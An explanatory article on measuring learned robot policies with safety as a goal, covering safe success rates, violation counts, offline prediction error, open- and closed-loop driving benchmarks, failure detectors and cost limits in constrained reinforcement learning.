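# How the evaluation of learned robot policies changes when safety is a goal

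## What is measured with and without a safety goal

A learned robot policy is a rule that turns a robot's observations into actions, and engineers fit it to data rather than write it by hand. The observations are typically camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, often with a written instruction such as "put the can on the plate". The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes two main ways to train such a policy. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and training favours those that bring more reward. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy on demonstrations by an expert, usually a person steering the robot through the task. Many policies studied today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained policies that map images and an instruction to robot actions.

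A rollout, or episode, is a single run of a policy from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, uses a fairly typical protocol in which the scene is reset, the policy acts for a fixed number of steps, and the process repeats, usually 20 times per task in simulation and 10 times on a physical robot.

### The traditional yardsticks

A predictive metric scores a policy without running a robot, by measuring how closely a model's output matches recorded data, such as the next state of the scene or the action an expert took. It fits most naturally with behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as ordinary supervised learning from an expert's states to the expert's actions. *Point Policy* (2025) gives a simple version, which averages the squared difference ‖a − π(o)‖² between the expert's action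 a and the policy's action π(o) over every recorded observation o in the demonstrations. Such scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they may not predict what the robot will do. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compared 67 metrics on held-out recordings with success on the robot and found none that could compare different types of policy.

The other measure is the success rate, the share of rollouts that reach the task's goal. Failures and timeouts stay in the denominator, as *ManipScope* (2026) specifies. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call it the dominant metric in the literature and complain that papers often report it without defining success. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it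 a success. Automatic checks also depend on how success is defined. *SOLE-R1* counts a success if the goal condition holds at any moment of the episode, whereas Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, require it to hold for ten consecutive steps. An object that rests in the right place for one step and then rolls off would count as a success only under *SOLE-R1*'s check.

Success rates also change with conditions that nobody meant to test. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the laboratory was reorganised and in none of 8 afterwards, with the same starting arrangements of the shirt.

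Researchers are interested in generalisation, meaning performance in conditions that differ from those of training. *X2Real* (2026) lists the usual changes as new objects, surroundings, instructions, task set-ups and robot bodies. The usual measure is still the success rate, taken once without the change and once with it. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) ran fourteen policies on 8,000 pairs of cases, each with an unchanged case and a version in which an event alters the scene, and reported the difference between the two success rates. It also reported the share of originally successful cases that failed after the change. This share matters because a policy can lose some cases and gain others, so the difference between the success rates can be small even when many cases newly fail.

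A high score is weak evidence of generalisation unless the test conditions are deliberately changed. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers in March 2026 alone that reported results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks with written instructions. They then trained a small model that could not read the instructions and instead looked up each task by its index number. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four suites. The policies at the top of the table may still have general skill, as Jiang and colleagues note, but their scores cannot establish it.

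Efficiency, the other common addition, covers the demonstrations or trials on real hardware that a policy needs, its training time, its computing time per action, the time it takes to finish the task, and the energy it uses. A policy that needs fifty demonstrations is more useful than an equally successful one that needs five thousand.

A robot can score very well on prediction error, success, generalisation and efficiency and still knock over a glass on its way to the plate. Some evaluators have measured the motion itself without setting a formal safety goal. *RoboEval* (2025) added measures of fluency, precision and coordination, along with collision counts, and found differences between policies that success rates did not show, although success rate still separated the policies better than any other single measure. But to judge a policy by its collision count, someone has to decide how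 many collisions, and of what kind, are too many.

### What a safety goal adds

That statement is a constraint, a condition that the robot must not break. A violation is an event in which the robot breaks it. In work on physical contact, the constraint is often a limit on force. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) recommends also limiting how fast the force rises and the total push it delivers over time. Other constraints concern the objects. *PACT* (2026) counts a run as safe only if the gripper's fingers never poke an object outside the intended grasp, nothing falls, and no object tilts beyond 60° while out of the gripper's hold. Constraints can also concern the order of events. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot touching a clean bowl after handling raw food, a violation that no single snapshot of the scene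 would reveal.

A cost is a numerical penalty for unsafe events, recorded separately from the reward for doing the task. If a designer combines the two into one total, a low total could mean clumsy work, excessive force or caution, and the total alone doesn't show which.

Severity is how far a violation goes beyond its limit. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show one way to compute it, using a formal language for rules about signals over time. Their robot had to push a bowl across a table without touching the table. The rule was that whenever the contact sensor reads above 100, the height of the robot's hand must exceed 0.25. The score at each moment is the larger of two margins, 100 minus the sensor reading and the height minus 0.25, because the rule holds if either is positive. The score for the whole run is the lowest of these scores. A negative score means the robot violated the rule, and its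 size shows how severe the violation was.

In the same example, the safety margin can be misleading because it is largest in runs where the robot never reached the bowl. The sensor reads about 20 when the robot touches nothing, so a run without contact scores about 80, while runs that push the bowl score slightly above or below zero.

Violations also differ in how long they last. A gripper that presses too hard for a moment and one that does so for half a minute each count as one violation, so Huang and colleagues also count the time steps spent in an unsafe state.

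Zhang and colleagues group all these measures by objective into safety, task and efficiency. Their survey covers tasks that require sustained contact ("contact-rich" tasks), such as inserting a peg, polishing a surface or massaging a person.

- **Safety** takes in violations, cost, contact force, speed and acceleration, the stability of the controller, and the safety of people nearby. It extends to how safe people feel: one experiment on robot-assisted dressing used a seven-point questionnaire.
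- **Task** takes in the success rate and the reward, but also partial progress, such as how much of a vegetable the robot has sliced.
- **Efficiency** takes in energy and the various times listed above.

Some quantities belong under more than one heading. Energy is both a running expense and a measure of how hard the robot can hit something. Prediction error also becomes relevant to safety, since some systems use a learned model to forecast unsafe contact. Generalisation has no heading of its own, but it should be checked for every measure. For example, a policy in an unfamiliar kitchen might succeed as often as before but be less safe.

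The survey's main point about the three objectives is that they often conflict. A robot that limits its force may fail to seat a tight peg, and one that learns under constraints may need more data. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a safe method to have a lower raw success rate or take longer to train than an unconstrained one, and ask whether it clearly reduces unsafe contact or risk to the hardware in return. In polishing, however, the objectives can align, since a controller that tracks the target force closely does better work and is also more stable. Where the objectives conflict, success and safety need to be reported in separate columns.

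### Success against safety

Sorting each rollout by two yes-or-no questions gives four outcomes.

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal reached** | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| **Goal not reached** | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

An ordinary success rate does not separate unsafe successes from safe ones. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is resting on the can. The bottle falls when the policy moves the can, but the can reaches the plate, so a conventional checker records a success.

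Their definitions are simple. For rollout i out of N, let Sᵢ be 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if there is at least one violation and 0 otherwise. Then:

- success rate: SR = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ
- violation rate: VR = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ
- safe success rate: SSR = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)
- unsafe success rate: USR = (1/N) Σ SᵢVᵢ

Every success is either safe or unsafe, so SR = SSR + USR. All four rates are fractions of the total number of rollouts. The unsafe share of successes is instead USR divided by SR, so it can be large even when USR is small.

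The safe success rate cannot be calculated from the success rate and the violation rate, because violations can occur in both successful and failed runs. Across the four policies that Luo and colleagues tested in simulation with ordinary instructions, the success rate was 33.74% and the violation rate was 69.66%. With those rates, the safe success rate could have been anywhere from zero to about 30%. It was 9.84%, so roughly seven in ten successes were unsafe. The violation rate also cannot be inferred from the success rate. Peng and colleagues found two policies with success rates of 32.0% and 31.8% whose violation rates differed by about six percentage points.

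An invented example shows how much the rankings can differ. Suppose we run three policies 100 times each on the same task. Policy A takes risks, policy B takes fewer, and policy C never moves.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe successes | 63 | 76 | 0 |
| Unsafe successes | 27 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe failures | 5 | 18 | 100 |
| Unsafe failures | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Success rate** | **90%** | 80% | 0% |
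| **Safe success rate** | 63% | **76%** | 0% |
| **Violation rate** | 32% | 6% | **0%** |
| Unsafe share of successes | 30% | 5% | undefined |

Policy A has the highest success rate, at 90% to B's 80%, but B has the highest safe success rate, at 76% to A's 63%. Policy C has the lowest violation rate because it hardly acts. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can get a low violation rate this way, so some benchmarks also record engagement, that is, whether the policy acted on the task at all.

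The safe success rate, which Luo and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both treat as a headline figure, is not enough on its own. It penalises both recklessness and idleness, but it does not distinguish safe failures from harmful ones. If the robot had broken something in each of B's 18 safe failures, the safe success rate would still be 76%, while the violation rate would rise from 6% to 24%. The idle policy C scores zero, the same as a policy that fails and causes damage in every run.

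A weighted score requires a weight that the rollouts cannot determine. Suppose each success earns one point and each rollout with a violation loses w points. A then scores 90 − 32w, B scores 80 − 6w, and C, which stays still, scores zero. A is best when w is below about 0.38, B is best from there up to about 13.3, and C is best beyond that. The choice of w depends on how bad a violation is relative to a missed success, and that depends on whether the robot might damage a paper cup or somebody's hand. This is a good reason to publish the counts themselves, as Zhang and colleagues advise, and to report severity beside them, since the table counts a light brush and a crushed hand as the same event.

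Researchers calculate prediction errors from recorded data and use training runs to measure how unsafe a policy is while it is still learning. Most success and violation rates come from simulators, using either existing benchmarks with added safety checks or new ones designed around safety. Physical trials add force measurements and people's own judgements, and records from robots in use may contain events too rare to appear in any trial.

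## Tests on recorded data and what prediction error says about safety

To calculate a predictive metric for a policy, an evaluator keeps some demonstrations out of training and gives the policy each recorded observation in turn. The policy's prediction never changes the next observation, a limitation that *PGN* (2026) notes for a navigation system. If the policy turns left where the expert turned right, the next image still comes from the expert's route. Researchers call this open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, as they would on a working robot.

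### How the scores work

A dynamics model predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and an action a. Its usual score is the one-step log-likelihood, the average of log p(s′ | s, a) over the recorded steps. The score is high when the model gave high probability to the states that followed.

For a policy, the usual score is the action error. Many recent policies output several future actions at once, so Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, averages the absolute error over all of them:

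MAE = (1/NHJ) Σₙ Σₕ Σⱼ |âₙₕⱼ − aₙₕⱼ|

Here â is the predicted action, a is the expert's, N is the number of recorded frames, H is the number of steps the robot would execute before planning again, and J is the number of joints. Errors grow the further ahead the policy predicts, so scores aren't comparable between policies with different values of H.

Validation loss is a different quantity, although people often use it for the same purpose. It is the loss that training minimises, calculated on held-out demonstrations. For some policies this is an action error, but diffusion policies learn to remove noise from corrupted demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this at every level of noise. In Cowling's experiments, the held-out loss of diffusion policies rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

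In driving, a planner outputs a path, and evaluators measure how far each planned position p̂ₜ lies from the position pₜ that the human driver reached. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the path:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

The nuPlan driving benchmark, from *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), also scores errors in the vehicle's heading and a miss rate. All of these open-loop scores measure how closely the planned path matches the human's. The benchmark checks for collisions, speeding and leaving the road only in its closed-loop tests.

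### Why a low error can accompany unsafe behaviour

An imitation policy learns from states that the expert visited. After a mistake, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the demonstrated states. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, and we count the steps the robot spends in unsafe states. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t, measured on the expert's own states. A test on recorded data estimates ε, the average of εₜ over the episode.

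Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it incurs no extra cost. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case the policy never recovers, and that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total, cost 1 each. Adding up over the episode gives

extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

If the policy could recover immediately from every mistake, the extra cost would be at most Tε. With a constant error probability of 0.1%, the sum in the middle allows an average of about 5 unsafe steps in an episode of 100 steps and about 20 in an episode of 200. Immediate recovery would reduce these figures to 0.1 and 0.2. The score on recorded data is the same in every case, because it doesn't depend on what the policy does after a mistake.

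This is a worst case, and many robots can drift a little without harming anything. The derivation also treats a mistake as all or nothing, but continuous actions never match exactly, so someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as a mistake. Still, small deviations can plausibly build up in practice. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that drives slightly too slowly. This lowers its progress score by around 2% over four seconds of recorded driving, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

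Averages can also hide rare large errors. Suppose policy A is 1 cm off at each of 1,000 steps, while policy B is 0.5 cm off at 999 steps and 20 cm off at the other. The mean error is 1 cm for A and about 0.52 cm for B. Squaring the errors gives more weight to large ones, but B still scores better, with a mean squared error of 0.65 cm² compared with 1 cm² for A. The large error has no effect on the median. If the arm was next to somebody's face at that step, B is by far the more dangerous policy. An evaluator would need to look at the largest errors and where they happened.

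Finally, these errors measure how far a planned path is from the recorded one, but not in which direction. Suppose a human driver passed a parked car with 0.4 m to spare. One planner's path runs parallel to the driver's but 0.5 m closer to the parked car, and another's runs 0.5 m further away, in free space. Both have an ADE and an FDE of 0.5 m, but the first path hits the car. A planner that stayed 0.6 m further away would score worse than the one that crashed. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related point in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a recorded path is only one driver's response to one situation. An evaluator who treats it as the correct answer will mark down other paths that are just as safe.

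### Do offline scores predict success?

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) compared models' offline prediction errors with how well they drove in a simulator. Two models with the same error could drive very differently, although choosing better validation data and a better metric considerably improved the correlation between error and driving quality.

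The same problem affects learned dynamics models. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named it in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train a model to predict the next state accurately, then use it to choose actions that earn a high reward, hoping that better predictions will lead to higher reward. The researchers tested this with 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but the trend did not hold when accuracy was measured on data that covered more of the possible states.

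In a further experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They altered only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly, so an evaluator who saw only the likelihood would have chosen the worse model. This shows that a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee a higher reward. We can't infer how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers searched for one deliberately.

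For robot arms, the standard reference is robomimic, a 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues of learning from human demonstrations. It compared checkpoints, copies of a policy saved at different points in training. According to Cowling, it found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

Recent results for VLAs are more mixed. *AutoEval* (2025) calculated the action error of five policies, including the VLA OpenVLA, on 400 recorded trajectories and found only a weak correlation with success on a physical robot. Even the ranking of the policies by error depended on whether the actions were normalised. Open π₀, another VLA, had the largest error in raw actions, but Octo had the largest after normalisation.

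Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Critical Interval MSE* that the trouble arises partly because most of a demonstration hardly matters. A gripper can carry a bottle along many routes, and these harmless differences dominate the average error. The grasp is short and has to be precise. They had an AI agent watch the recordings and mark the decisive segments, then calculated the error in those segments, correcting for small differences in timing and for how the robot combines successive predictions.

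The test of the new measure used 27 VLA checkpoints in simulation and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. An ideal error measure would have a correlation of −1 with success. The ordinary squared error had a correlation of −0.61 and the new measure −0.87. When the checkpoints differed only in how much data they had trained on, the ordinary error was misleading, with a correlation of +0.90, while the new measure's was −0.70. The improvement largely disappeared when the backgrounds and table textures changed, and results on a physical robot were inconsistent when different people had collected the training and validation data.

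This is good evidence that an offline score can help developers choose between similar policies, but weaker evidence about safety. Huang, Zheng and colleagues summarise the errors by their median, which is sensible for predicting typical success but discards the rare large errors that could hurt someone. The marked segments may also leave out the movement between grasp and placement, when an arm can knock over a glass.

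Cowling's study is less encouraging. He trained four types of policy, two of them VLAs, on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm putting a ball in a basket. He then compared the action error of 82 checkpoints with their success in 930 rollouts on the physical arm. Within each type, checkpoints with lower error succeeded more often, but the correlation was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce, and it disappeared among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations. Across types, at 200 demonstrations, policies with higher error generally succeeded more often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Part of this reversal may come from the different values of H.

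The policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its starting position. Tests on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved in the end. Staying still may even lower the measured error, since recordings often begin with a pause in which holding still is correct. When Cowling cut these pauses out of the training data, success rose from 5% to 49%.

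The policy with the lowest error hardly ever moved its arm, so it could also have had a very low violation rate. This is another reason to record engagement.

In rollouts where the arm started moving, the action error was informative about success, with a correlation of −0.81 for SmolVLA, one of the two VLAs. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and the other VLA, π₀.₅, had almost the same error and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the rollouts that started. Their overall success rates were 38% and 73%, because SmolVLA often failed to start. These results come from one task on one arm, under dimmer light than in the recordings, and most checkpoints had only ten rollouts.

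These studies compare offline scores with success, so they don't show whether the scores also correlate with violations. There is reason to expect a weaker correlation, because demonstrators try to avoid violations and their recordings therefore include few situations that test how the policy acts when a violation is close.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving

Driving researchers have tried to fix the problem by putting safety into the open-loop score itself. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a planner's path for the next four seconds, simulates the car following it through a recorded scene, and checks the result against rules. Its aggregate score is

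PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. Either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. The two paths past the parked car would now get very different scores.

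Wang and colleagues asked whether these scores predict performance on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The researchers collected published results for 15 methods and found complete pairs of scores for 8.

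| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---:|
| Aggregate score (PDMS) | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) | 0.83 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0.71 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0.45 |

The aggregate does much better than plain displacement error. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for displacement across seven methods, which was not statistically significant. The figures in their table give a weaker correlation of about −0.14.

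Eight methods are too few to show that collisions matter less than progress. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the collision term's correlation is roughly −0.4 to 0.9, and the interval for progress lies almost entirely inside that range. The collision scores also all fall between 97.8 and 99.5, so small differences decide the ranking. One method, SafeDrive, has the best collision score but ranks fifth in closed-loop driving. Leaving it out raises the collision term's correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67.

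Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, saying that the closed-loop test penalizes slow driving. But they also say that the scoring protocol behind these eight results counts slow driving in a separate efficiency measure. Timeouts could still contribute, but the explanation needs to be checked against the individual routes.

A more basic problem with using these correlations to judge safety is that the driving score also counts route completion, so a method can score well mainly by getting further. Wang and colleagues found that a formula using only drivable area and progress also reaches a correlation of 0.90, so a formula that ignores collisions can predict the driving score as well as one that counts them. Testing whether the open-loop collision term measures safety would require comparing it with collisions in the closed-loop test.

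In *iPad*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a driving planner and tested 20 of its checkpoints, chosen at random from those after the tenth pass through the training data. Progress and the aggregate open-loop score correlated positively with closed-loop performance, but both collision-related terms, NC and TTC, correlated negatively, so checkpoints that scored as safer on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests.

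This sample is also small, and the checkpoints are far from independent because they come from two versions of a single planner. If the collision scores worsened late in training while the driving improved for other reasons, that alone could produce a negative correlation. The two studies also make different comparisons, since Wang and colleagues compared methods and Guo and colleagues compared stages of training.

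Guo and colleagues suggest that the cause is traffic that doesn't react. In an open-loop test, other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. If the planner cuts in front of another car, a real driver might brake hard or swerve into a third vehicle, but the recorded car carries on as before, so the manoeuvre may look safe. Wang and colleagues think that open-loop tests therefore overrate both aggressive and timid driving. The tests can also be too harsh. If the planner slows down more than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, where a real driver would have braked.

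Closed-loop simulators reduce this problem but may not remove it. In nuPlan's reactive mode, vehicles respond to the planner. But pedestrians and cyclists, whom a car can hurt most easily, still follow their recordings because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

### Predictors that warn of failure

Predictive metrics remain safety metrics when the model's job is to predict failure. A failure detector, or runtime monitor, watches a policy at work and gives a warning when its failure score crosses a threshold, so that the robot can stop or a person can step in. Here a wrong prediction has a direct safety meaning. Four measures cover most of what an evaluator needs:

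- The missed-alarm rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the detector gave no warning.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it gave at least one.
- The warning time is the time between the first warning and the failure.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. Of all the moments at which the detector puts the risk at 10%, about 10% should end in failure.

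Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false alarms, so neither rate means much alone. *Pre-VLA* (2026), which checks a VLA's actions before the robot executes them, reports both, as false passes and false rejections.

Detection speed is harder to report fairly. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines mean detection time as the average time of the first warning among failed rollouts that received one. A detector that catches only the obvious early failures would look fast on this measure, because the failures it missed don't count. Detection time is also measured from the start of the episode, so it has to be compared with the time when the failure began. A warning that arrives after a glass has tipped over counts as a detection but has no safety value. *FailureSpot* (2026) plots the average detection time next to the average time at which failures began.

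Several VLA detectors set their threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs few assumptions about how the scores behave. *SAFE* (2025) runs the detector on a set of successful rollouts, averages the failure scores at each moment, and adds a margin wide enough that at most a chosen share α of successful rollouts, such as 5%, should ever cross the threshold and cause a false alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same method and notes that it requires new successful rollouts to be statistically interchangeable with those used to set the threshold. Moving the robot to a different kitchen may break this condition. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that satisfies it could still miss most failures.

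Failure detectors perform worse on new tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a detector that also has to identify the kind of failure when it gives its first warning. This matters because a dropped object and a wrong object call for different responses. With seven kinds of failure, guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The best version reached 39.3% on tasks it had seen in training and 25.9% on new ones. On a physical robot, with five kinds and a 20% chance of guessing correctly, the best figures were 57.2% on seen tasks and 21.7%, hardly better than guessing, on new ones.

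These detectors also tend to count only unfinished tasks as failures, so a threshold set on successful rollouts would treat unsafe successes as normal. Most of the successes in Luo and colleagues' simulated tests were unsafe, and a detector calibrated on them would miss most of the violations in them. A detector needs labels for violations as well as for failures to warn of unsafe behaviour.

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) report a near-perfect AUROC of 99.3% for a monitor of imitation policies (not VLAs), trained on about 500 simulated rollouts per task. AUROC is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen unsafe case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. It is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on how common unsafe cases are, but that frequency matters a great deal in use. About 40% of the rollouts in their training data were failures,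 and a robot that people rely on should fail far less often.

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its rollouts. A detector that never warns is 99% accurate but useless. A second detector catches 95% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts, so its accuracy is 95%, lower than the first detector's. In 10,000 rollouts, the second detector catches 95 of the 100 failures and gives false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 successes. Only 95 of its 590 warnings, about 16%, are right.

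The same detector looks very different at other failure rates:

| Share of rollouts that fail | Failures caught per 10,000 rollouts | False alarms per 10,000 rollouts | Share of warnings that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 3,800 | 300 | 93% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

A detector tested on data where 40% of rollouts fail could be right in 93% of its warnings, but if only 1% of rollouts fail in actual use, 84% of its warnings could be wrong. For half of the warnings to be right at that 1% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. *FailureSpot* reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on failures and on successes. A detector that never warns therefore scores 50%, instead of the 99% it would get for ordinary accuracy at a 1% failure rate. But balanced accuracy doesn't measure how often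 warnings are right. Calculating that requires the failure rate in actual use, which has to come from records such as crash reports for deployed vehicles.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after a warning. If the robot pauses for a second and looks again, five unnecessary pauses for each real failure may be acceptable. If a person has to walk over and restart it, they may soon start ignoring the warnings. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates monitors together with the interventions they trigger. It restores the robot and policy to an earlier state, tests whether an intervention from there can still rescue the task, and compares the options by what each takes to finish the task.

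## Cost and violations in safe reinforcement learning experiments

A robot trained by reinforcement learning often starts with no information about which actions are dangerous, so it may have to do something unsafe before it can learn to avoid it. Evaluators therefore need to measure safety during training as well as the safety of the finished policy.

### A limit on average cost

Most of this research uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step t the robot receives a reward rₜ and, separately, a cost cₜ, and the problem is to find the policy that does the following:

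maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]  subject to  E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over episodes, d is the limit, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. In experiments, researchers usually drop this weighting and compare the total cost of an episode with d. The cost is often 1 for each step the robot spends in a forbidden area, so a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 such steps per episode. A policy that meets the limit can still enter the area in every episode.

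Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, use a heating system to explain why it helps to keep cost separate from reward. Requiring a comfortable temperature and then minimising energy use is easier than deciding how much energy a degree of discomfort is worth. People can also discuss a limit on cost before training, whereas the effect of weighting cost against reward is hard to foresee.

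Many algorithms do combine the two during training, but with a weight that adjusts itself. These are called Lagrangian methods. The policy maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the recent cost per episode and α is a step size. The weight grows while the policy's cost is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* why this tends to overshoot. The weight takes time to grow, so the policy stays unsafe for a while, and once the weight is large the policy becomes too cautious. The cost can then swing above and below the limit, and a single average taken at the end of training may not show these swings at all.

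Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, was the first standard set of simulated tasks for this problem, according to Eckel and colleagues. Its results consist mainly of three numbers. The finished policy's average return shows whether it learned the task, and its average total cost shows whether it stays within the cost limit. The cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps, shows how much unsafe behaviour occurred during training.

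Safety-Gymnasium (2023) added robots and tasks to Safety Gym and tested more algorithms. GUARD (2023) tests one family of algorithms on a broad set of tasks and robots, and a third suite covers policies that learn from recorded data. These suites changed the tasks more than the measures, since they still measure safety mainly by the finished policy's average cost, sometimes normalised. GUARD also reports the cost rate.

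More detailed measures have come mostly from papers that propose new algorithms. Researchers who propose an algorithm have an interest in measures on which it does well, so it's worth checking what each measure leaves out.

### How often and how far over the limit

Suppose we record the total costs C₁ to C_N of N episodes. Two simple measures are

- over-limit rate = (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ > d]
- mean excess = (1/N) Σ max(0, Cᵢ − d)

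where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate shows how often the policy exceeds its limit. The mean excess also shows by how much, and episodes within the limit count as zero.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measures of both kinds throughout training. It compares three rules for adjusting λ. The classical rule, described above, adds up past violations. The PID rule, named after a standard industrial controller, also reacts to the current violation's size and rate of change. The paper's own rule, ADRC, estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them. Its target also starts at the policy's current cost and tightens gradually, so the rule deliberately tolerates some violations early on.

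In one of their tasks, a simulated car pushes a box to a goal while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25. They combined each rule with several learning algorithms, including PPO and TRPO, two standard ones that restrict how much the policy can change in one update.

| Algorithm and rule | Over-limit rate | Mean excess | Average excess while over the limit | Average cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
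| PPO, classical | 68% | 21.5 | 31 | 43.4 |
| PPO, PID | 62% | 12.4 | 20 | 33.7 |
| PPO, ADRC | 42% | 11.7 | 28 | 29.2 |
| TRPO, classical | 55% | 10.5 | 19 | 31.0 |
| TRPO, PID | 45% | 7.3 | 16 | 25.8 |
| TRPO, ADRC | 29% | 3.4 | 12 | 20.5 |

The paper does not report the average excess while over the limit, but dividing the mean excess by the over-limit rate gives an approximate value. With TRPO, ADRC does better than PID on every measure. With PPO, ADRC exceeds the limit less often than PID but by a larger amount, about 28 compared with 20 for PID. The runs varied a lot, so this difference may be due to chance, but the over-limit rate alone would not have shown it.

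TRPO with the PID rule averaged a cost of 25.8, almost exactly the limit, and exceeded the limit 45% of the time. This is about what we should expect, because if an algorithm steers the average cost towards the limit and the cost swings evenly around it, the policy will exceed the limit about half the time. To exceed it less often, an algorithm generally has to aim below the limit or reduce the swings, and aiming lower may sacrifice reward.

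The abstract of the ADRC paper claims reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in violation magnitude and 67% in average cost. These figures match a comparison with PID on one task, in which a racing car drives to a goal, using the best of three values of a tuning parameter. In the main results for the same task and algorithm, the reductions were about 35%, 55% and 39%. These are still substantial, and they better indicate what someone might get without searching for the best setting.

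### Rare but very costly episodes

Policies with very different risks can meet the same limit on average cost. Suppose the limit, d, is 25. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode meets it, and so does one that incurs 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%.

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean cost | 25 | 25 |
| Over-limit rate | 0% | 5% |
| Mean excess | 0 | 23.75 |
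| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

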